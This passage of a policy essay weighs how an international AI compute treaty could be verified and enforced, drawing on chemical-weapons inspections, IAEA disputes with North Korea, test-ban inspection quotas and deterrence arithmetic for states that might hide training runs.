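The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state much less power. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote to stop it. Under managed access, the inspected state can protect its secrets by covering sensitive displays, logging off computers and having inspectors choose a random sample of rooms. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the convention offers little evidence of how a government would react to one.

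If the council deadlocked, Article XII of the MIRI draft would still let any member state act alone on "credible evidence". That state could hack the suspect project to sabotage it, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The draft calls these protective actions a last resort. The attacking state would have to publish its reasons, the other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Under Article II, any unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accused could not defend its run as harmless.

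This is dangerous because one veto could block an inspection that might have shown an alarm to be false, while the other side remained free to attack. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. A rule like the one for chemical weapons would be safer, with enough neutral states on the council that the accused state and its allies could not block an inspection.

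### Two suspected sites in North Korea

Nuclear inspectors followed similar steps in North Korea in 1992 and 1993. The country had declared a small quantity of plutonium and said it had separated it from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analysed samples of the plutonium and the radioactive waste. The waste suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared, and the declared plutonium suggested that there was waste the inspectors had not seen. Hans Blix, the agency's head, compared the two to gloves that do not match, according to the statement to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993).

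Blix said that states often make mistakes in their reports and that closer investigation normally clears them up. The agency resolved some minor inconsistencies this way. To resolve the main ones, it wanted samples from two sites that seemed to hold waste. North Korea had let officials into one of them, which it described as a one-storey building. Satellite pictures later showed a lower storey hidden by landscaping. At the other site, someone had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

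The agency first asked for an informal visit, since this seemed easier for North Korea to accept. After more than two months of talks, it formally demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and on 12 March announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board found North Korea in breach on 1 April. In May the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply, according to a United Nations account.

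Fifty-one days passed between the formal demand and the finding, almost twice as long as the example site needs for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. North Korea also used the longer delay to destroy evidence. In May 1994 it removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). The agency could never confirm that the original declaration was complete. An AI treaty could preserve evidence better, because the verifier would hold hashes of the old records and could treat missing data as a failed check. It would still face the same difficulty if a state refused to admit inspectors.

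Access worked better at Kumchang-ni, a North Korean site where the amount of excavated soil had led some observers to suspect an underground reactor. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* recounts that North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit but accepted food aid instead. In March 1999 it signed an agreement that let American experts measure and film all the underground areas but photograph only agreed facilities above ground.

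In May 1999, a team of 14 visited the North Korean site, according to the State Department report reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). After a guided tour, they spent two days crossing the tunnels repeatedly, at their own pace and on a route they chose. They found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The United States concluded that the site did not violate its 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found the tunnels still empty a year later.

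The visit resolved a false alarm, but it took about five months to arrange after talks began in December 1998, and North Korea received 600,000 tons of food. The visit also cleared only one site. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme elsewhere to enrich uranium for weapons.

The Kumchang-ni inspection is a good model for inspecting a building that might contain undeclared AI chips, because inspectors can see whether the chips are there. It is a weaker model for a declared data centre, where the dispute is over what the chips computed in the past. Inspectors would have to settle that from records, much as the IAEA tried to reconstruct North Korea's past nuclear activity from samples.

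### Three inspections or seven

Governments also disagree about how much doubt they can accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws a lesson for AI from the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but also an opportunity for spying. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

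He expects the same dispute over AI, made harder because better analysis helps a verifier find a forbidden run but also lets it extract more secrets from the same data. A series of reports that each contain only a total could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computers are. The prover also has to consider what its rival's future AI systems might infer from data the rival stores today.

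Daley thinks these fears could set off a cycle. The prover restricts what it shares, which leaves the verifier less certain. Opponents of the treaty in the verifier's country then use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the prover's fear of spying. Opponents of a nuclear test ban had argued this way about a real technique, muffling a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. They assumed the conditions in which it would work best, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do and what would happen to a state that was caught.

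He proposes designing monitoring so that the answer about compliance can be separated from other information, and so that the prover can check what the verifier collected and kept. The hashes and sealed rooms in Cankaya's system are meant to do this. Daley considers it conjecture that any such system would withstand a hostile state, and no safeguard in the treaty could stop intelligence agencies from combining its reports with other sources.

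The cycle is plausible, but better detection does not always expose more information. When a test raises fewer false alarms, fewer honest sites face the later steps of an investigation. If engineers reduced the error rate in the earlier example from 1% to 0.1%, about 10 honest sites, instead of 99, would have to disclose more records. Daley's argument applies mainly to improvements that come from collecting more data or drawing more conclusions from it.

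Joint tests could narrow the political dispute by giving both governments the same error rates to argue from. The international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which unofficial groups could begin before governments negotiate.

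### When the risk of exposure deters cheating

A verifier may not need to catch every violation. Cankaya bases this argument on *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a paper by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to go undetected. It is deterred when the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain.

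Suppose a secret training run would be worth $10 billion to a state, and the penalty for cheating would be $50 billion in lost trade. A detection chance of just over 20% would be enough to deter the state. The table shows how the required detection chance changes with the gain and with the chance that other states impose the penalty. All the amounts are invented.

| Gain from cheating | Penalty | Chance that a detected cheat pays it | Detection chance needed |
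|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 billion | 100% | 20% |
| $10 billion | $50 billion | 25% | 80% |
| $10 billion | $50 billion | 10% | Impossible |
| $1,000 billion | $50 billion | 100% | Impossible |

In the second and third rows, a penalty is doubtful even if the instruments work perfectly. The other states might disagree about the evidence or not want to give up trade with the violator, or some of them might believe its excuse. If a cheat has only a 10% chance of having to pay the penalty, even certain detection costs it an average of $5 billion, which is less than it gains. Agreeing on penalties before anyone has cheated could therefore improve deterrence more than a better sensor would.

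The last row represents a decisive lead, such as a model that would give its owner a lasting military advantage. No detection rate is high enough to deter a state that can keep the model after being caught, because the gain is larger than the penalty. Daley similarly points out that detecting a run after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning.

A state whose run is stopped in time is penalized and gains nothing. With the figures in the last row, cheating would not be worthwhile if the chance of stopping the run before it finished were above about 95%. A treaty meant to prevent a decisive lead would therefore have to rely more on fast detection and a working shutdown than on punishment.

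A government's incentive to cheat also depends on what it believes about the technology. Scher and colleagues call the incentive illusory because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that agreed would see nothing to gain by cheating, but one that thought it could control the system might expect an enormous gain.

### Whether imperfect checks are enough

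Daley argues that limited monitoring can be worthwhile if each side mainly wants warning of what the other is doing. In his example, the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but neither has to limit how large its runs are. Missing a small run would do little harm, since the purpose is to avoid being surprised by a large one. He expects such a deal only if neither country thinks a small lead would last and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

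Governments have shown faint signs of wanting this. War on the Rocks reports that, before Xi's visit in September, Bessent called "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers very important. In the dialogue that followed, the two governments have shown an interest in warning but not yet a willingness to be checked.

The opposing view is that one small hidden project could succeed. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept down the number of nuclear states but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring the bomb. If a single superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, an AI treaty with a similar record would be a failure. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that small sites are hard to find, which adds to the concern.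 On these assumptions, no achievable level of verification would be enough. Scher and colleagues still favour a treaty but would supplement its inspections with limits on research and the threat of force.

Harack and colleagues are optimistic about verifying rules for data centres, even though they assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Their optimism depends on five years of serious effort.

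Other sceptics reject the comparison with weapons. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the computing power, factories, talent and energy behind it. This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty could list and ban dangerous uses of AI. It is less persuasive against a compute threshold, because inspectors can count computing power and chip factories.

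The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a state could achieve with the computing it can hide. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need eight years to train it, which gives imperfect checks many chances to find the site. If 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, a single failure of those checks could be decisive. As better algorithms reduce the computing needed, checks that were adequate when the treaty began could become inadequate.

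A country that expected a decisive lead might also refuse to sign. Daley points out that a trailing state would welcome warning of its rival's progress, but the leader would have no reason to provide it. If the leader signed and later changed its mind about the value of its lead, it could obstruct inspections or withdraw, even if every instrument still worked.
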